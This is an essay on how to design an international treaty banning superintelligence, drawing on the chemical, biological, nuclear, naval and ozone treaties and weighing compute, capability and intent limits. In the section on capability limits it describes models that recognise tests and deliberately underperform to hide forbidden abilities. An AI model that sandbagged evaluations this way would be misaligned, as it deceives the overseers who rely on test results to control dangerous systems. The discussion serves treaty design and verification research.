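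The draft would set up one body for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification. Even if countries adopted all of it, the Biological Weapons Convention would still have no inspectors. After 54 years without inspections, the convention is a poor precedent for signing a short ban first and adding inspections later.

### An open-ended ban with exact lists

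The chemical convention also starts from an open-ended ban. Its Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. Under this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army drops it on a town.

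This criterion alone would be of little use to inspectors, because industry handles a huge number of toxic chemicals and inspectors cannot see intent. An annex therefore names the chemicals that most need watching. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the annex's three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by how much peaceful use they have.

| Schedule | Chemicals listed | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
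|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no use except as weapons | Sarin | 100 grams, for laboratories doing permitted research |
| 2 | Possible weapons use, some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Possible weapons use, large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes |

The ban and the lists work together in five steps:

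1. The ban makes every chemical weapon illegal, including agents that nobody has invented yet.
2. Each party reports which sites on its territory handle scheduled chemicals above the set amounts, along with any weapons it holds.
3. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites and compare what they find with the reports.
4. A serious mismatch is a breach in itself. If inspectors find five kilograms of undeclared sarin, they do not have to prove what its owner meant to do with it.
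5. If an unlisted weapon turns up, the ban already covers it, and the parties can add it to a schedule so that inspectors look for it in future.

A treaty with only the lists would invite chemists to design something just outside them.

Routine inspections reach only the sites that states have declared, but a party can request a challenge inspection at any location on another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, although it can shield secrets unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and even a successful inspection might reveal its intelligence sources.

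The OPCW can investigate a breach, but its member states decide what to do about it. They can suspend some of the offender's rights, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the Security Council. In 2018 they also gave the organisation the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Several states opposed this, so the members had to vote. The dispute then prevented them from adopting the next year's budget by consensus (CBW Events). China still objects to how often members vote, and its delegate complained at a conference in November 2025 that they increasingly call for a vote by default (China Daily, 2025). The investigators also work slowly. Their fifth report, published in January 2026, was on an incident in October 2016 (OPCW, 2026).

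Despite these disputes, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong record on declared weapons. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* counts 193 parties in December 2025 and reports that the last declared stockpile was destroyed in 2023. *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025), written while Arias led the organisation, puts the total destroyed at more than 72,000 tonnes. No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention never required its parties to declare stockpiles.

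### Adding Novichoks to the lists

In March 2018 attackers in the English town of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, later died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

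The schedules did not list any Novichok agents. Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but, as Costanzi and Koblentz explain, kept them out of the negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid publicizing a new kind of poison. The agent used in the attack was still banned under the general purpose criterion. But the omission affected inspection, because no state had to declare a laboratory that made Novichoks.

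Two rival proposals followed. The table traces them from submission to effect. It uses the texts of the decisions in the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) and the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and Costanzi and Koblentz's account.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two families of Novichoks |
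| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of chemicals, which only partly overlap with those families |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal by consensus |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council declines to recommend the Russian proposal, because members disagree about the fifth group |
| April 2019 | Russia objects to the joint proposal, which sends it to the conference of all parties |
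| September 2019 | Russia drops the fifth group |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The OPCW notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

The process took 600 days from the first proposal, and the last 180 were a fixed waiting period after the notification. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that the changes did not need national ratification, which would probably have made the process much longer. A single objection could delay the change but not block it, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The outcome was also something of a trade, since one of the groups kept from Russia's proposal was the carbamates, a class of poisons that the United States had researched as weapons during the Cold War.

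The delay gave parties time to avoid declaring some facilities. Parties do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled, and in April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the site where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks were first developed. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new entries.

The new lists also had gaps. One entry named a single compound, while others covered whole families. Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this would let a state develop close relatives of that compound. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type agent that was not on the schedules.

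UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the convention's compliance problems or only hid them for a while. The doubt is fair, because whoever made the Salisbury agent was already breaking the ban. Listing the agent afterwards could only help inspectors find later stocks.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after sarin rockets killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), and by 2016 the OPCW appeared to have verified the end of the programme. But OPCW investigations later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that inspectors were never able to confirm Syria's declaration.

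The inspectors knew something was missing because they had a written declaration to compare with their samples and documents. But they could not make the government of Bashar al-Assad explain the gaps. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which did it little harm, and Russia repeatedly used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria.

The breakthrough came only after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the OPCW found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some of the type used at Ghouta. In August it verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, still does not expect a completely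 accurate declaration.

The inspections had some value. They removed a large declared arsenal in the middle of a civil war and recorded the gaps within a few years, whereas the Soviet biological programme stayed officially hidden for about two decades. But inspectors reached the remaining weapons only when a government wanted them to. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty with any state that let inspectors into its declared data centres but hid another one.

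### What a ban achieves on its own

Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way commentators feared and gives the biological convention a major part of the credit, while accepting that many people call it weak. The convention established a norm against these weapons. No government today openly claims a right to them, and the Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its own.

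It is harder to say how much of the restraint comes from the treaty. Germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The United States renounced them in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature. The ban therefore had little depth for many members, who were giving up weapons they did not much want.

This probably also explains why the negotiations were so fast. The United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts in August 1971, and the convention opened for signature the following April. Armies valued chemical weapons more, so a ban on those took another two decades, even though the biological convention committed its parties to keep negotiating one.

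The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that states may not join a clear ban on a weapon they value highly. Governments negotiated it in about four weeks of meetings in 2017. It forbids parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has, and neither has any NATO member. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to accept verified disarmament without knowing who would verify it, because the treaty leaves the parties to choose an authority later.

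Supporters reply that they wanted the treaty to create a stigma against nuclear weapons, which may take decades to change the policies of nuclear-armed states. That is a reasonable hope for weapons that have existed for 80 years. A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone builds it, so its supporters cannot wait for a stigma to develop.

### What carries over to superintelligence

Governments will find a ban easier to accept if they see superintelligence as they saw germ weapons, as a threat to its owner. Scher (2025) argues that they should see it this way in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on MIRI's draft agreement. Like Miotti, Scher warns that superintelligence could destroy its builder too, whereas nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents. But Scher also concedes that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous, that companies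 rather than governments build it, and that more powerful systems are also more dangerous. For now, the leading states treat advanced AI much more like a nuclear weapon than a biological one.

Drafters of an AI treaty could not simply copy the general purpose criterion. It works for chemicals because an owner of nerve gas rarely has a convincing peaceful explanation. A company building superintelligence would say, probably sincerely, that it wanted to cure diseases, but the danger would be the same. The open-ended article would have to ban systems based on what they can do or how dangerous they are, which is harder to define.

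The two-part structure is more promising. Suppose a treaty forbids superintelligence in general terms, and an annex lists the large data centres and training runs that parties must declare. A company then finds a way to make its models far more capable through many small runs, each below the annex's limit. If the treaty had only the annex, this work would be legal. If it had only the ban, the work might be illegal, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing it. With both, an employee could report a possible breach, and the parties could add the method to the annex.

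That last step would be much less useful for AI than for chemicals. If it took as long as the Novichok change, developers would have 600 days, enough to release several generations of models. Everyone else could also learn the method from a public annex that described it, and a similar worry kept Novichoks off the original schedules. The chemical convention can survive the late discovery of a violation. After Salisbury, governments could still analyse the poison, expel diplomats and amend the lists. They might not be able to respond after someone built a superintelligence, so an AI treaty would have to rely more on finding violations early.

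In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had already called for binding, globally agreed rules on AI in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018, and its record is good evidence for part of their case. States have let foreign inspectors into commercial plants and have destroyed weapons they had paid for. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, and states negotiated for decades before they created the OPCW.

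The most common objection is that software and research are harder to list and inspect than chemicals. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* applies this objection to chemistry, arguing that the chemical convention relies on controlling toxins, precursors and production facilities, while AI moves the risk to algorithms, datasets and models. The objection is even stronger for a treaty on AI itself, because someone can copy a trained model onto a few drives or send a research idea in an email.

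Hardware is a partial answer. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processing component of nearly all advanced AI chips, and says a data centre with 50,000 of these chips can draw as much power as a town. The MIRI draft would require clusters larger than about eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to be moved into monitored facilities. A cluster of eight cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000 when Scher spoke. The draft also borrows the challenge inspection, which a party could use if it suspected a secret data centre.

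Scher is less confident about small data centres and calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. So a drafter could probably write schedules for chips that work somewhat like those in the chemical weapons treaty, but a research ban would remain closer to the biological weapons treaty, with a general prohibition and few reliable ways to check compliance.

Drafters who copied the weapons conventions would also make the ban permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties including the biological convention and the nuclear prohibition, and found that none set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Few governments want the ban on nerve gas to expire, but many would hesitate to give up superintelligence without knowing what would allow them to reconsider.

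## Defining what the treaty restricts

A treaty that bans dangerous AI has to let developers work out which projects to stop. Drafters can define the restricted activity by the computation or hardware it uses, by what the resulting model can do, or by what the developer intends or brings about. The choice matters most for when inspectors can check compliance. Developers plan the size of a training run in advance, so inspectors can check it before the run starts. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until at least part of the training is over. If the treaty restricts an outcome, such as losing control of a superintelligence, proof of a violation would come too late to be useful.

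### Limits on compute

Most detailed proposals limit compute, though not because their drafters consider it the best measure of danger. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence, describes a limit on capability as preferable. It limits compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, whereas computing operations are fairly easy to define and count.

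Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same numbers in the MIRI draft and give a reason for each:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of 2025.
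- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty cannot withdraw them, but it can forbid large modifications.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A run of 10^22 would occupy sixteen H100 chips for about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that amount by accident.

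For a run that needs approval, the developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors can monitor the run. The draft also defines how to count FLOP, because chips perform more operations per second when they store each number less precisely. It uses either the raw total or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower a run's count by changing the format.

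The draft treaty lets its technical body exempt large training runs that pose no threat, such as training a model to drive cars. Small runs that use better methods fall below the limit. This is the more serious problem, and it gets worse over time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds compute limits in only four. These are the MIRI draft, a plan for a global "pause button" on AI training, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

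| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Permission or monitoring from | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
| Pause button plan | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence from 10^18 |

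The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand mainly because their drafters have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress, so they put the ceiling below models that already exist and leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The START treaty of 1991, for example, made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand warheads. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would let developers continue under licence and forbid only much larger training runs.

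The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and that compute for such runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer at 10^26 would take about 17 months to reach 10^27, and a ceiling of 10^27 would stop nobody until then. Since no one knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, the choice of ceiling also depends on how much drafters worry about setting it too high.

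A low ceiling is harder to enforce. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need a little over a day for a run of 10^24 FLOP, but more than three years for 10^27. One hundred H100s could finish the 10^24 run in about four months, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. This is why the MIRI draft also requires every cluster above sixteen H100s, twice the size the 2025 book described as clearly safe, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

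The two proposals that share a ceiling of 10^27 also set different limits on speed. A data centre running at Aguirre's maximum speed could reach that ceiling in just under four months. At the maximum Miotti and colleagues allow, it would take more than three years, which gives other states far longer to notice a run heading past the ceiling.

### How a fixed limit decays

If training methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a training run of C FLOP matches one that would have taken C × g^t FLOP when the treaty was signed. With g = 3 and t = 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow runs equivalent to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at signing. To hold the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

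Scher and colleagues use 3 for g, a figure that Ho and colleagues derived in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho, who led that earlier work, now gives a best guess of about 10 in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho puts an 80 percent probability on a range from 2 to 50.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | What a 10^24 limit admits after three years, in FLOP at signing | Limit that would hold capability constant | Years until the limit is a thousand times looser |
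|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10^27 | 10^21 | 3 |
| 20 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^18 | 1.8 |

If Ho's best guess is right, the strictest ceiling in current proposals would within three years be as permissive as the loosest is now. To compensate, the parties would have to lower the strictest ceiling to 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in under a day.

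Cheaper hardware makes this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If a training run costs $100 million when the treaty is signed, training an equally capable model three years later would cost about $1.7 million with g = 3 and about $46,000 with g = 10.

The figure of 10 is very uncertain. Researchers usually get such numbers by finding models that match an earlier one with less compute, and few suitable pairs exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about 10 from this method, with results from 2 to 400, and warns that the method is quite unreliable. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that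 implies an absurd efficiency gain of more than 200 million times.

Scher has also revised the figure upwards. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Scher published a month after the draft agreement, finds a gain of 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how one averages the results. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the results varied wildly between capability levels and that newer models may be tuned for benchmarks. But the commenter agreed that 3 was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall roughly thirteenfold over the following year.

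Other estimates are still close to the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools several measurements and arrives at roughly 2 to 3 times a year at fixed performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three more between about 3 and 4. Much of this evidence concerns pre-training, the long first stage of training, or the price of running models, so it leaves out many of the gains from post-training, which a treaty would need to cover.

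The right g also depends on what the drafter wants to prevent. Estimates like Scher's measure how quickly followers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, often by learning from the leader's model. They are relevant if the drafter wants to stop today's frontier abilities from spreading to smaller developers. They probably overstate how fast runs below the ceiling could surpass today's frontier, because developers would have no stronger model to learn from.

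A treaty's ceiling on training compute could itself slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that these gains depend heavily on scale. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only a twentyfold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold at the frontier. If this is right, some of the measured progress came from running the same few inventions at larger scale, and a ceiling would prevent further gains of that kind. The evidence is thin, though, since the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP.

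Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest, so a ban on new algorithms alone would leave a large gap. The MIRI draft also covers data, and limits runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. A fixed compute limit won't last more than a year or two without some restriction of this kind, however unpopular that restriction is with researchers.

### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

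Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between the size of a training run and the strength of the resulting model. In this form of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A treaty that ranked the two models by training FLOP would have treated GPT-4.5 as more dangerous, although it is the weaker model.

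The computation used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count. Much of it goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and a developer could argue that this is use of the model rather than training. The treaty should state explicitly that this computation counts as training. It should also require successive runs on the same model to be added together, or developers will split one large run into several small ones.

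A count of training computation leaves out the computation used to run the finished model. Developers can get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that if this makes permitted models dangerous, governments may have to monitor use as well as training. That would be a much larger task, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. But dangerous amounts of reasoning might still need a large cluster, which, Barnett notes, inspectors would already be watching.

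In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance and needed 3 percent of its training compute. Counting only the compute used to train the small model leaves out most of the compute that went into producing it. Drafters could add the larger model's compute to the total, but then almost any model trained on text from a frontier system would exceed the limit, including many harmless ones.

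Distributing a training run across many small sites can hide it without reducing the total compute used. A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each, linked over the internet and running at a quarter of full speed, would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but no single site is large enough to require a declaration. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A competent state could probably disguise the traffic, and lowering the permitted size would bring more ordinary users under inspection.

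### Limits on capability

A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly than a limit on compute. It could ban any model that can conduct AI research without human help or guide a novice through making a pathogen, however little compute was used to train it. More efficient training would not weaken the limit, and large but harmless models would be allowed.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a plan of this type. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the group wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) writes that under the plan, the two governments would agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

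The main difficulty is that a model must exist before anyone can test it. Barnett calls verifying a model's deletion an unsolved problem, because the largest downloadable models fit in about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. If testers first find a forbidden ability in a finished model, other states cannot be sure that every copy has been deleted. The MIRI draft partly avoids this by letting inspectors demand checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model) and halt training if they find worrying abilities.

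Testing during training works only if the testers can keep up. Gan models progress on an index that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but if progress accelerates in this way, a three-month argument over a test result could take up the entire second half.

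A capability limit also doesn't stop hardware from improving. In Gan's example, computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause. After two years, a follower that would have needed 12 months to catch the paused leader needs less than six months. The leader therefore has less than half as long to respond to cheating, even though the capability gap is the same.

Test results are easy to dispute, even between honest testers. A treaty might forbid models that can complete more than half of a set of month-long research projects. American testers who allow an hour of computation per project could measure 40 percent, while Chinese testers who allow ten hours measure 70 percent for the same model. Both would have tested it correctly, so the treaty has to specify which testing conditions to use. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that nobody has a good way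 to convert a score into a level of risk.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Frontier models increasingly notice signs that a task is artificial, and sometimes mention this in their written reasoning. A model that recognised a test for forbidden abilities might deliberately do badly, and a developer or government could train it to do so. Testers can disguise their tasks, or briefly train the model on them to bring out hidden abilities, but neither method is certain to work.

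A sensible treaty would allow a training run to be stopped because of a high score on a capability test, but would never accept a low score as proof of safety. A model cannot fake the ability to solve a hard problem that it has not seen before, so a high score is good evidence of danger. A low score may only mean that the test failed to detect the ability.

Developers who know the exact test questions can train a model to fail only those questions. But if the questions are secret, developers cannot tell in advance whether they are complying, and Kaplow saw that ability as the main advantage of a rule over a standard. Drafters could publish which abilities are tested and under what conditions but keep the questions secret, as examiners do.

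### Limits on purpose or outcome

Article I of the MIRI draft forbids parties to develop or seek to develop superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence by a possible outcome, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition covers methods that nobody has invented yet, whereas a ban on machine learning alone would, according to the draft, encourage researchers to find another route.

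No inspector could safely test for this outcome, so in practice inspectors would look for evidence of intent before or during a project, such as internal plans, recruitment and employee testimony. Intent is a poor guide to danger here, for the same reason that the chemical convention's general purpose criterion is hard to copy. A test of intent might catch a small company that promises investors superintelligence but has no realistic way to build it, and would miss a much larger company that trains a stronger model and calls it an office assistant.

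A ban based on purpose also misses accidents. *If Anyone Builds It* compares its ban with a protocol that prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, which would not stop someone from making such a laser unintentionally. The draft treaty therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. This covers accidental development but makes the ban far vaguer, since a hostile reader could apply the phrase to most AI research.

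### How exact limits redirect competition

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set exact limits on rival navies' capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers of the time. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The limits worked well for the ships they covered. The powers scrapped dozens of these ships, many of which the treaty listed by name, and the battleship race stopped for more than a decade.

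The competition then moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Most recent cruisers had been smaller, but all five navies now built new ones at or near the maximum. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. Japan then built the Mogami class, whose ships each had fifteen guns of almost exactly that size, and replaced these with 8-inch guns after leaving the treaty system. Japan also designed the aircraft carrier Ryūjō to weigh about 8,000 tons because the Washington treaty did not count carriers below 10,000. No inspectors weighed the ships, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

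A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would probably have a similar effect. Developers would train many models just below it and move their best researchers to whatever the treaty did not count, such as better data or longer reasoning at the time of use. Diverted competition was arguably still an improvement at sea, where cruisers cost less than battleships and did less damage, and building them did not make battleships any cheaper. In AI it could undermine the limit itself, because research into efficient training makes the forbidden models cheaper for every developer who learns of it.

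### A general ban backed by numbers

Drafters can combine the definitions so that each covers some of the others' gaps. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* does this by requiring parties to presume that any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's training limits aims to create superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only the size of the training run and the lack of permission, whatever the developer's real purpose.

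The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for its developer. The developer may still argue that the model does not pose the risks in question. This approach is reasonable for paperwork and safety testing, but it suits a ban less well because the developer could keep training the model during the dispute.

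An invented article shows how a treaty could combine all three definitions:

1. No party shall develop superintelligence or permit anyone on its territory to do so.
2. A training run above the limit in the annex breaches clause 1 unless the treaty's commission authorised it in advance.
3. A party shall halt the training and use of any model that passes a danger test in the annex.
4. Compliance with the numbers in the annex is no defence if other evidence proves a breach of clause 1.

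Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model on medical scans with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the limit is 10^24. The group applies to the commission, shows its data and gets permission. If it starts training without asking, it breaches the treaty even if its intentions are good.

The article also deals with a company that strengthens its models through many small runs, as in the earlier example. Clause 2 does not apply, but clause 3 requires the project to stop if a test finds a checkpoint dangerous. If the model hides its abilities, only clause 1 applies, and a breach of clause 1 is harder to prove.

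Clause 4 will meet the most resistance. It denies developers the certainty that numbers are supposed to give, and a government could use it to harass a rival's companies. The commission could reduce this problem by ruling in advance on any fully disclosed project. Honest developers could then be sure whether their projects were allowed, but they would have to show their plans to foreign officials.

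The annex would still need frequent revision. As its limits become outdated, more dangerous projects fall outside clause 2, and the parties have to rely on tests and evidence of intent, which are easier to dispute. The Novichok amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 600 days. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a compute limit would become about 44 times looser in that time. Even with a threefold yearly gain, it would become about six times looser.

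## Adding binding rules to a framework, as the ozone treaties did

A compute limit would need regular revision, and the ozone treaties have the best-known procedure for changing numerical limits without asking every state to ratify the change. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It is damaged by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and by halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. In 1985 governments agreed on a framework convention that did not limit any of these chemicals. By 1996 industrial countries had to stop making CFCs for almost all uses.

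### From research duties to dated cuts

The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* commits its parties to research, monitoring and the exchange of information. It also requires them to control activities, but only if those activities are found to damage the ozone layer or to be likely to do so, and only as far as each party's means allow.

Governments had tried to agree limits on CFCs at the same time, but each side favoured the measure that would cost it least. The United States and its allies wanted a ban on CFCs in spray cans, which they had largely introduced at home already. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, and its factories were not yet running at full capacity. The convention did at least settle how its parties could adopt and amend protocols, so they did not have to design a procedure when negotiations resumed.

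Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of a hole that appears in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. According to a United Nations (2018) handbook, discoveries like this one prompted both ozone treaties. The Antarctic paper came too late to prompt the convention, but it did increase the pressure for a protocol. Scientists had still not proved that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

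The protocol named five CFCs and three halons. Each party had to freeze its consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. For halons, parties only had to freeze consumption, from 1992. Similar limits applied to production. An earlier draft from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, had the deadline for the 50 percent cut in square brackets, as either eight or ten years after entry into force, and negotiators settled on nine and a half years.

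The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990) set an unusual default, under which the 50 percent cut would happen unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for two thirds of the parties' consumption, voted otherwise. The limits would therefore have tightened even if the parties had deadlocked.

The limits apply to groups of chemicals, and each party weights its tonnage by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6, so a country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-115 has a weighted total of 1,300. It can start by cutting whichever is cheaper to replace. An AI treaty could weight computation similarly. The MIRI draft limits training to 10^24 FLOP and post-training to 10^23, so in effect an operation in post-training already counts roughly ten times as much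 as one in training.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can adjust or amend the protocol. An adjustment changes the timetable, quantity or weight for a chemical already on the list. Adding a chemical or creating a new institution requires an amendment.

An adjustment goes through four steps:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
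3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, as long as it has a majority among developing countries and a majority among the rest.
4. Six months after the UN notifies the parties, the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

An amendment also needs six months' notice and a two-thirds vote, but it binds only the states that ratify it. Under the convention's general rule, it would enter into force after two thirds of the protocol's parties had ratified it, which today would mean 132 states. The parties have avoided this by setting a much lower threshold in the amendments themselves. The amendment adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 needed 20 ratifications, according to a UN notice that the New Zealand Parliament published.

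UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, and UNEP's *Amendments* lists five amendments.

| Meeting | Main adjustment | Main additions by amendment (year in force) |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 | Ten more CFCs, two solvents and a fund for developing countries (1992) |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons to end by 1994, CFCs by 1996 | HCFCs, which had begun to replace CFCs, and methyl bromide, a pesticide (1994) |
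| Vienna, 1995 | First end date for methyl bromide | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Earlier end date for methyl bromide | Licences for imports and exports (1999) |
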